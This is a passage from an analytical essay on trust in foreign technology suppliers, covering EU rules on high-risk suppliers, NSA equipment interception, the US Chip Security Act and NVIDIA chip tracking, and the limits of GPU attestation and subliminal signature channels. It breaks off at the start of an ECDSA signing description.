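On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make much of the toolbox binding. The Commission said that supply chain security now also involved risks from the supplier itself, particularly dependence and foreign interference (announcement reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation). The law would call these "non-technical risks". They include the likelihood that a foreign state could make a supplier disrupt its service or put hidden vulnerabilities in its products, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says EU law has never addressed such risks before.

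Under the draft procedure, the Commission would first decide whether a country posed cybersecurity concerns by looking at its laws on access to data and at cyberattacks attributed to it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Another firm, CMS, lists further criteria, including a lack of legal remedies and rules that make companies report vulnerabilities to the state in advance. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. A government that learns of a flaw before customers can fix it has time to exploit it without asking the supplier for a backdoor.

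The Commission would then identify the suppliers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defines a high-risk supplier as one established in such a country, or controlled by that country or by one of its companies or nationals. A supplier under such control would therefore remain high-risk even if it moved its headquarters to Europe. The Commission could also designate a company individually.

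Finally, it would decide which equipment counted as a key asset, and so where restrictions should apply. The rules could reach 18 critical sectors, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, and would require operators to remove high-risk suppliers from sensitive parts of mobile networks. Operators would have at most 36 months to do so after the list of suppliers was published, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). High-risk suppliers would also lose access to EU funding, public contracts and the bodies that set technical standards, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

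The draft also keeps a system of technical certificates. To earn the highest level, a product has to withstand testing against skilled attackers. But the maker of a certified product that counts as a key asset could not use any components from a high-risk supplier in it, so the supplier's nationality can override good test results.

Member states had more doubts about the method than the aim. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (May 2026) records that governments wanted to know how the Commission would identify suppliers and to have more say in the process. Several asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had a proper legal basis. The Commission relies on its power to regulate the single market, arguing that different national rules fragment that market. But member states are responsible for national security, and deciding which foreign country is a threat looks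 very much like a national security decision.

At the end of November, Politico reported that the governments had dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they would keep the power to restrict individual companies and remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The proposal is not yet law, and the final text may differ because Parliament has an equal say with the governments.

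The retreat will not necessarily help Huawei, which the EU is still trying to remove from critical systems. But it will be harder to explain why a company is high-risk without an official statement about the country that could compel that company. The governments also showed that they could share the Commission's worry about a supplier's home state but depend too much on trade with that state to say so.

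### How far courts will let suspicion go

Elisa, a phone company, applied in 2022 to use Huawei equipment in Estonia. The authorities refused because they considered Huawei a high-risk manufacturer, and Elisa challenged the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) summarises the advice that Tamara Ćapeta, one of the court's legal advisers, gave in March. She thinks a member state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer is a risk to national security, but not on "a general suspicion". The state must assess how the operator would use the particular equipment and what could go wrong, and a national court must be able to review whether the ban is proportionate.

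This would preserve the Australian test in a narrower form. A state could rely on China's power over Huawei, but would have to show why that power mattered for a particular piece of equipment. That should be easier to show for the software that runs a national network than for a few rural antennas. Ćapeta's opinion does not bind the court.

She also thinks that operators generally have no right to compensation unless the burden on them is disproportionate. In June, however, a Danish court ordered the state to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, because the removal had gone beyond mere regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). Governments may find exclusion less attractive if they have to pay for it.

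### Trade, alliances and Huawei's offer

China says that the European proposal has more to do with trade than with security. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June, it objected that non-technical risks were an arbitrary basis for excluding companies, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. As Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reports, a Chinese trade promotion body asked the EU to judge technology by its performance, which would amount to going back to looking for flaws.

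Europe has its own manufacturers to protect. Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia gain when an operator has to replace Chinese equipment. Protectionism doesn't explain Australia's ban well, because Australia has no major manufacturer of mobile networks and gave up a cheap supplier. In Europe, fear of losing trade with China recently weakened the rules.

American conduct gives the trade explanation more support. In May 2019, during what OXIL describes as complex trade negotiations with China, the government put Huawei on a list that restricts sales of American technology to it. Days later Trump said that Huawei might be part of a trade deal. In 2018 he had announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. Selling chips to ZTE while keeping its equipment out of American networks was not strictly inconsistent, but allies could reasonably wonder how much of the American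 warning was a bargaining position.

Washington pressed its allies to exclude Huawei, but for a long time it had little success. By February 2020 the company had announced 90 contracts for 5G, nearly half of them with European operators, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2020). In August 2018 Australia's ban covered commercial networks, while the American ban covered only the government and its contractors, so Australia can't simply have been copying the United States. American chip restrictions led Britain to exclude Huawei after months of lobbying had failed to do so.

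*5G and National Security*, from the Brussels trade-policy think tank ECIPE, offers a better general explanation. It argues that the Australian measures grew out of distrust between governments with conflicting aims, and that future security reviews would focus more on a foreign state's control over its suppliers than on the suppliers themselves. A company can do little about that control by improving its products.

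In May 2019 Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, said in London that the company was willing to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, including Britain's. Ren had already said that he would rather close the company than harm its customers. A government could have attached penalties to a written agreement and used any breach as grounds for removing Huawei's equipment. But it would still have had to detect the breach, and Huawei might have had to hide the breach if Chinese intelligence had ordered it.

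Only the Chinese government could have promised not to give such an order, and other governments would have had no good way to check that promise either. Germany asked the United States for a no-spy agreement of that kind after the revelations of NSA surveillance in 2013, and the United States refused.

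## How the same suspicion reached American chips

Australia's rule does not name a country, so a government can apply it to American suppliers as easily as to Chinese ones. Evidence for doing so has been public since 2013, when Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, began giving journalists a large collection of the agency's documents.

### Intercepted routers and the operation against Huawei

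In one of the documents, dated June 2010 and published in May 2014 in Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*, an NSA manager described how the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers abroad. Staff redirected the parcels to a secret location, where the agency's hacking unit put beacon implants into the devices, repacked them and sent them on. A beacon contacts whoever planted it once the device is in use. The manager wrote that one beacon had called back after several months and given the NSA a way to explore the network around it. A photograph from the same collection shows people opening a carton with the logo of Cisco, the American router maker.

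Cisco said it did not work with any government to weaken its products. Its chief executive, John Chambers, asked President Obama in a letter to limit such operations. In 2015 the company said it would ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses with no obvious connection to them.

Nothing in the document suggests that Cisco helped. The compulsion test concerns what a government can order a supplier to do, and here the NSA didn't need to order anything. Cisco could have truthfully promised that its routers left the factory without a backdoor, and the customer would still have received a router with an implant. Attestation would catch some tampering of this kind, because altered firmware gives a different measurement. It might miss an extra component soldered to the board, because that component isn't part of the code that the device measures.

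Two months earlier, in March 2014, the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* had published documents on the NSA's operation against Huawei, which the agency called Shotgiant. The NSA had broken into servers at the company's headquarters in Shenzhen, read employees' email and copied the source code of some products. Many NSA targets used Huawei equipment, and the code would have let the agency's engineers look for the sort of flaws that British inspectors were looking for in Banbury, without having to report them. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the operation but said that the United States did not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive.

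### Huawei's reply in 2020

The revelations about Crypto AG appeared in the same week of February 2020 as the American allegation that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding WSJ “Backdoor” Story* cited the Snowden leaks as evidence that the United States had long been getting into other countries' networks, and called the news about the CIA-owned Crypto AG "yet additional proof". It dismissed the allegation against Huawei as "nothing but a smokescreen".

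On 13 February, Huawei's product security team also published *Statement on Media Reports Concerning Eavesdropping by CIA-controlled Crypto AG* (2020). The team said it had investigated all Huawei's suppliers and found no dealings with Crypto AG or the two firms that took over its business. Customers had to rely on Huawei's word for this.

The argument is a weak defence of Huawei, because American spying is no evidence about what Huawei can do, and both countries may well tamper with equipment. But the argument deserves more attention from a third country choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. By 2020 the public evidence that the United States had tampered with exported equipment was better than the evidence that China had, partly because nobody had leaked Chinese files comparable to the leaked American ones.

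### The Chip Security Act

The dispute over AI chips began with a public proposal. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, described a bill that would require regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Foster said the startup block would be harder to build.

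Later that month the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Foster was among the sponsors of the House version. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill's only immediate requirement was that chips have a way to verify their location within 180 days of its passage. The Commerce and Defense departments would then have studied further mechanisms, such as protection against tampering or throttling (deliberately slowing a chip down), and the government could have made these compulsory within two years. Exporters would have had to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted, tampered with or misused a chip. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification.

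The clause that supporters of the bill describe as a ban on the features foreign buyers fear would only stop the act from being used to require them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the clause, which says the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The Commerce Department could not use the act to demand a kill switch, but NVIDIA could still build one and Congress could still demand one later. CSIS reads the draft as stricter and says it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. That reading is hard to reconcile with a study of throttling.

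Accounts of the act also differ on data. The Action Fund says the act would verify where chips are, not what they compute, and that companies would keep the location data unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS says the act would let the commerce secretary monitor how chips are used after export and collect data from exporters. A host would have to wait for the regulations to know how much Washington would learn about its data centres.

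### The H20 summons and NVIDIA's denial

NVIDIA designed the H20 chip for China, reducing its performance to stay within American export limits. The Trump administration restricted its sale, then lifted the restriction in July 2025. A few weeks later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to CSIS, the regulator relied on claims from American experts that such chips could reveal their users' location or be disabled remotely.

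The regulator published no test results, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor in the H20. Researchers had shown that software could check the location of another NVIDIA chip, the H100. This made it plausible that somebody could add a location check to the H20, but it was not evidence that NVIDIA had done so. The regulator treated what American politicians wanted to do as if it were already a defect in a product on sale.

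The Chinese complaint was reasonable as an argument about the future, though, and close to the one Australia had used against Huawei. Members of Congress were openly trying to make NVIDIA add a function to exported chips, and one had said he wanted unlicensed chips not to start, so China could already see how an American government might use its power over the company.

Durdu, in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that Chinese authorities also called in ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and other companies to explain why they relied on the H20. Media linked to the regulator called the chip unsafe, technologically inferior and bad for the environment. The last two complaints are unrelated to backdoors and suggest that Beijing also wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips.

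NVIDIA's "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." responded to both the Chinese and American governments, denying that the company's chips contained these things and arguing that American policymakers should not require them. NVIDIA recalled that when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, governments and industry worked together to remove them. It said the law rightly obliges companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. It also called for "independent validation" of products, but the post mentions no independent examination of the H20, so it gave a Chinese buyer no way to check the company's denial.

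NVIDIA also distinguished hardware from software, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The Action Fund quotes this sentence in support of the bill but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because a location check required by law is not optional, even if it runs as software on the customer's own server.

### Trackers in the shipments

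On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, whose servers contained NVIDIA and AMD chips. Most of the trackers were in the packaging. One source said that a 2024 shipment of Dell servers also had small trackers inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme.

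If the report is right, the authorities added hidden devices to American computers on their way to foreign buyers, as the NSA had done with routers, but for a much narrower purpose. A tracker lets investigators see where a box went without revealing anyone's data, and customs and police forces have used the method against smugglers for decades. The report also does not contradict NVIDIA's denial, which concerned its chips. But a buyer who opened a server and found a transmitter could not easily tell that it was only for tracking, and the manufacturer might be unable to explain it.

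Durdu concluded instead that Washington could enforce its export rules by tracking shipments and so did not need to build surveillance into the chip. This argument has some merit, but a tracker stops being useful once someone removes it. Smugglers had learned to look for trackers, and Reuters' sources described resellers removing them.

### From optional software to a condition of business

NVIDIA's position on tracking changed quickly in 2025. In May, Reuters noted that the company had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Foster replied that much of the technology to do so was already in the chips, and independent experts agreed. The Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as acknowledging that location software was "technically feasible to develop". In December, NVIDIA announced the monitoring software now called Fleet Intelligence.

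The first claim may have been true in May, when there was no such service. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, found in NVIDIA's documentation that the processors already contained the key needed for location checks and lacked only the software. A host should therefore be careful with any claim that a chip cannot do something, since a software update may add the ability.

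Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. He has now admitted to Congress that some chips did reach China, but he says NVIDIA did not know, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. A Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. This does not concern backdoors, but it does show that a confident statement from NVIDIA's chief executive about where its chips were could be wrong.

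Pressure to join the monitoring grew in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a November report that cloud providers in the region were joining a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds. A Chinese news item, 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), noted that the company had not given a start date or explained whether customers must add the tool to older equipment. It also cautioned against mistaking the tool for a satellite locator built into the chip or a remote off switch.

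The announcement came the week Huang was due to testify to Congress. New Commerce Department rules had also just required companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because the department thought the risk of diversion there was unusually high. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get chips.

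NVIDIA had changed the terms for its foreign customers under heavy pressure from the US government, but not under a statutory order to track its chips, because the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The company resisted for more than a year and argued its case in public, then gave way without a published order. This is some of the best evidence a host has on the compulsion test. The change was also public, unlike anything that happened at Crypto AG.

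The same announcement included a new team for "global intelligence" and national security. NVIDIA said the team's members would have government experience and would deal with people in the American intelligence community. According to Martin, the team will assess the national security risks of products, services and customers. NVIDIA has good reason to hire such people, given the scrutiny it faces over export controls. But a European regulator would certainly have counted an equivalent team at Huawei as evidence against the company, and a foreign ministry that remembers the consultants at Crypto AG may view NVIDIA's team the same way.

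### China's limits on foreign chips

China then imposed its own restrictions on American chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

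President Trump then agreed to let China buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had been telling agents not to bring it in. In February an American official told Congress that NVIDIA had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that none had been sent, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). By then, however, Tom's Hardware had reported that NVIDIA had an order and was restarting production. Slow American licensing was partly to blame for the lack of sales, which is therefore an imperfect measure of Chinese distrust.

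The rule for state-funded data centres is based on a chip's country of origin and requires no finding about the chip itself. The Western rules on Huawei, which Chinese officials call arbitrary, are similar. China's rule both protects its computers from American interference and guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market, so its motives are as hard to separate as Europe's. CSIS notes that Beijing had already used American export controls to justify investing heavily in domestic firms such as Biren and Moore Threads.

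### The bill in December 2026

The chip industry opposed the Chip Security Act from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking rules. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The Action Fund called this a trap, because the groups also wanted proof that the technology worked globally while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

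The softer bill that the committee approved in March 2026, with its longer deadline, would require a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, to the extent practicable with techniques feasible when the act becomes law. Rehman explains that the Commerce Department would choose among about four options, one of which is on-site inspections. The options differ greatly for a host, because an inspector who counts chips twice a year collects much less information than a server that can query every chip at any time, and the host's own officials can accompany the inspector.

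Foster undercut the industry's technical objection in November, when he told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had privately called tracking feasible. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. The account therefore comes from one interested party, but it is believable because NVIDIA was by then promoting Fleet Intelligence to customers as a way to see where their chips were.

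Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Operators would need a licence to run advanced GPUs, and a chip could connect only after the licence had been verified. The issuer could therefore stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. NVIDIA's comparison to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake would then be a fair description of the law.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Beijing condemned the plan, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 10 November the three measures were still only candidates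 for inclusion, according to *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for including the chip measures in the defense bill for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measures, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and that the text could appear within days. The location rules are therefore likely to become law, but on 4 December nobody outside the negotiations had a final version.

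### Whether tracking drives buyers away

CSIS warns that compulsory tracking could drive away foreign customers the United States wants to keep. It argues that if buyers see American chips as tools of American enforcement, suppliers in Europe or Israel can market themselves as neutral, even if their products are worse. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which cancelled or reconsidered F-35 purchases partly because they worried about American control through the jet's software. It also says that European and Asian firms used the Clipper chip as a selling point for their alternatives.

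The Action Fund replies that if Washington cannot tell where chips go, it will either tolerate smuggling, which the fund estimates at 140,000 chips in 2024, or refuse to sell to whole regions. The fund argues that refusal would push countries in those regions towards Chinese suppliers faster than a location check would. It also rejects the comparison with Clipper, because a timed ping only places a chip within about 50 miles and gives nobody access to its data.

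The supporters probably have the stronger argument for the next few years. CSIS's examples are analogies, and the F-35 buyers were also unhappy about rising costs. No European or Israeli company sells anything close to a replacement for NVIDIA's best chips, and Transformer judged Huawei far behind in quality and scale. The November licensing rules fit the fund's prediction that Washington would restrict regions it could not monitor, and Rudometkin's reaction suggests that buyers will accept monitoring to get chips. CSIS's warning is stronger over a longer period, because a customer that accepts tracking today may also start paying for an alternative.

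CSIS also points out that a chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor, so officials can't tell much about its use from its location. It concludes that Washington should require cloud companies to verify their customers and monitor high-risk work. This should worry hosts more than the location check itself, because if American officials agree, as the November rules on remote access suggest, they will want to know more about what happens inside foreign data centres even after they can verify where the chips are.

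Other governments have said more about getting American chips than about what information the chips might send back. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed export limits that would have given some EU countries less access than others. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, thereby taking on some of the enforcement. That November the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced NVIDIA chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met strict security and reporting requirements.

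The European Union has made the most far-reaching written commitments. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, so that technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". In the statement, the EU did not ask to examine the chips' firmware or to have a say in what information they report.

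## Where a host must take the exporter's word in chip attestation

A European data centre that buys American AI chips on those terms also gets their reporting system. Its engineers can check some of that system, but they must trust what NVIDIA and a few other American companies tell them about the rest. Tracing one report from the factory to the verifier shows which parts they cannot check.

This section uses the B300, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, as its example. The B300 produces its most detailed reports in confidential computing mode, which encrypts a customer's work and shuts out whoever runs the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) is the best independent account of the attestation process. The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, studied the older H100 by intercepting messages between its parts and reading NVIDIA's patents.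 According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, a single Blackwell GPU goes through exactly the same attestation process as the H100.

Confidential computing treats the data centre's operator as a possible attacker and the chip's manufacturer as honest. A host state that distrusts the manufacturer needs protection against it, which NVIDIA did not design its guarantees to provide.

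### The signing key

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret into fuses in each chip. Whenever the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which signs its attestation reports. Five certificates, each a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip or authority, connect that key to NVIDIA. The last is NVIDIA's root certificate, which NVIDIA signs itself.

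The host's engineers can verify every signature in the chain, and a counterfeit chip would fail this check. But they can't establish that the chip holds the only copy of its secret, because copying a key leaves no mark on the original. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the key is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system", but this describes the finished chip, not the factory equipment that set the fuses or any records the factory kept. Since the attestation key is derived from the secret and the firmware, anyone with a copy of the secret could presumably work out every attestation key the chip will ever use.

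Such a person could sign false reports in the chip's name, for instance to suggest that the host had tampered with it, and the host would struggle to prove otherwise. Cold War treaty designers faced this problem with seismic sensors meant to monitor nuclear tests. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that either side might disown a signed message by claiming that a defector had forged it. The sensor package therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, whereas a B300 arrives with its secret already installed.

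*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls NVIDIA's mechanisms strong but notes that they require "trust in the vendor key hierarchy". NVIDIA's contract does little to support that trust. In its terms, last modified in September, NVIDIA (2026) reserves the right to collect information about a customer's GPU, "including device unique identity key pair", and a key pair includes the private key. This is probably careless drafting, because NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation service mentions only the device's identity and certificates. Still, a host could not cite the contract as a promise that the private key stays in the chip.

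### Firmware and updates

Several small processors inside the GPU start it, manage it and prepare its attestation reports. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware NVIDIA has signed. The report contains 64 records with hashes of the firmware and settings. A match with the expected hashes shows that the firmware is unaltered, but the host has to take NVIDIA's word for what the firmware does, because most of the code is closed.

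Gu and colleagues could not establish which internal processor produces the attestation report. NVIDIA identified one in a talk and a different one in its patents. This makes no difference to a tenant, who has to trust both.

Gu and colleagues also tried to read the GPU's control registers, the locations through which a server monitors and configures it. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the 4.2 million or so locations returned a value. With confidential computing switched on, only 1,042 did, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of them are for. They worry that a dishonest data centre could use these registers against its tenants. A host state has the opposite problem, because in this mode its engineers can see almost nothing of the chip's internal state.

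Some of the GPU's control firmware comes with driver releases, so a routine update can change it. The host will see that the hash has changed. The host can decline the update, but only until NVIDIA revokes the version it is using. After that, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the user "must switch to an unrevoked version".

NVIDIA needs this power to retire versions with security holes. But it means a host cannot spend two years studying one version and then keep using it. The host also cannot write its own fix, because the chip would reject code without NVIDIA's signature. Crypto AG's customers had a similar choice when replacement memory chips arrived for their HC-520s.

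### The processor beside the GPU and the Intel stake

To provide confidential computing, the GPU needs a main processor from Intel or AMD that can isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server. Intel's version, TDX, produces a signed report called a quote. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the remote party checks the quote together with the GPU's report. Intel offers a service that verifies the quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns both results together. The host therefore has to trust two manufacturers, and on some boards a third, Microchip, whose security chip checks the GPU's first firmware.

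In 2025 the US government acquired almost 10% of Intel. The German technology publisher heise asked in *Intel-Chips* how far companies abroad could now trust an attestation from an Intel server in the United States. The TDX processors already running in Europe had the same keys, code and mathematics as before, but their owners, who had bought them before the government held this stake, now had to decide whether to trust a company with the US government as a leading shareholder.

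Intel says that the government has no board seat and no right to instruct the company or demand information, and must nearly always vote as management proposes. Even so, Intel warned American investors that the stake could hurt its business abroad, which brought in 76% of its sales in 2024.

The US government's stake in Intel probably adds little to its power over the company. As heise notes, laws such as the CLOUD Act already obliged American companies to cooperate with the authorities. Australia's test would have counted that obligation even before the government owned any shares. The stake also gives the government a reason to protect Intel's reputation, because it now loses money if foreign customers leave. However, the government is also an Intel customer, and Intel is developing a largely undisclosed "Secure Enclave" for the Defense Department.

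Crypto AG's customers never learned of the sale that mattered to them, whereas Intel's customers could read about this one in the news and react. A host can choose AMD's processors instead to avoid the shareholder, but AMD is also subject to American law. The host can't protect itself against the next such purchase, because servers stay in use for years and their makers' ownership can change at any time.

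### The verification service

Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, explain that NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) compares measurements and checks with a second NVIDIA service that the certificates are still valid. NVIDIA labels this arrangement *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* in its documentation. The service runs in a sealed environment that can attest to its software, so a customer who wants to verify the service has to trust the maker of another processor.

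A host can repeat most of the verification itself. NVIDIA supplies a verifier that customers run on their own machines and a program, Trust Outpost, that keeps local copies of the reference values and the list of revoked certificates. The host's engineers can use these to confirm that NVIDIA's service returned the right result for a given report. But NVIDIA still decides which reference values are correct, and American export officials would be unlikely to accept a pass that the host gave itself.

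Besides the report, each call to the service gives NVIDIA the caller's internet address, the GPU's unique identity and readings from the attestation software. NVIDIA could use these to record which chips each customer was using and when they started up. NVIDIA says it deletes the data once it no longer needs them to provide the service, keep it secure or fix faults, but the host has no way to check this.

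### Other ways out of the chip

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data move between the main processor and the GPU. They found small leaks. For example, some details about commands were unencrypted, and transfer times hinted at how much data was moving. They could not assess the path for CUDA, the NVIDIA software that lets customers' programs use the GPU, because its code is closed.

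Those leaks would help a spy inside the data centre, but an exporter would also need a way to get the data out of the building. A GPU normally has no internet connection of its own, but the server does, and NVIDIA's monitoring agent sends readings through it. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators run the machine remotely and can communicate with the GPU.

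Researchers have also published physical attacks on attestation, and CNAS notes that commercial mechanisms are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. These weaknesses should worry the exporter more than the host.

The host can watch the server's connections and block any it has not approved. The best way to leak stolen data from a rigged chip would therefore be to hide it in a message the host has approved.

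### Why a proof of privacy does not cover the chip

Supporters of property-based attestation can prove mathematically that an agreed message reveals nothing beyond its stated content. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre could use one to show that a training run stayed below an agreed computing limit without disclosing how much computation it used.

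A proof system is zero-knowledge if someone who knows that the statement is true, but doesn't know the secret behind it, could write fake records of the exchange that nobody can tell from real ones. The verifier could have written such a record alone, so all it can learn from the real one is that the statement is true.

This guarantee assumes that the prover follows the protocol, including choosing numbers at random where required. A rigged chip can depart from the protocol in two ways. It can send a valid proof followed by an unrelated second message, or it can send only the proof but choose the "random" numbers so that they encode part of the model. The verifier would accept the proof, and the theorem would still be correct. Removing the random numbers would not solve this, because they hide the secret.

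A host has to believe that the exporter built the mechanism as designed and added nothing to it. CNAS's claim that well-designed mechanisms need no secret monitoring is fair, but it applies only to the design. O'Gara and colleagues list leaks of chip owners' sensitive information among the problems that still need research.

### Simmons and the missile sensors

The United States was once in the host's position. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Gustavus Simmons, who worked on cryptography at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, recalls a 1978 plan that would have let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy all 1,000. A sealed Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether the silo held a missile, sign the answer and send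 it to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

The Americans could accept this only if each message contained a single bit, for missile or no missile. Ten more bits could identify a silo, because they can take 1,024 values. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) says that every expert had approved the protocol by the time it reached Sandia, which was helping with the hardware. Simmons realised that the Soviets could design their signature method to carry extra information. The NSA thought this would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice.

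*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the idea with a simple case. The country with the equipment on its territory, which Simmons also calls the host, uses a key to decrypt each message and confirm that it contains what the host expected. Suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and uses the first to signal a hidden 0 and the second to signal a hidden 1. A message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text, so the host finds nothing wrong.

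ScienceBlogs connects the plan to the SALT II arms treaty of 1979, but one of its readers doubted that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles in this way and suggested that Simmons had confused them with the later MX. The two countries never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Because the application was classified, he presented the problem in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) call this a ruse to get academics to work on the problem.

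### How much a signature can hide

Modern signatures have room for far more than one hidden bit. ECDSA, a widely used method, needs a fresh random number for every signature. In its 384-bit version, all the arithmetic uses whole numbers below a fixed public number *n*, which is close to 2³⁸⁴. "Mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k*. Let *d* be the chip's private key and *h* the hash of its report. To sign, the chip does the following:

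1. It picks a random number *k*.
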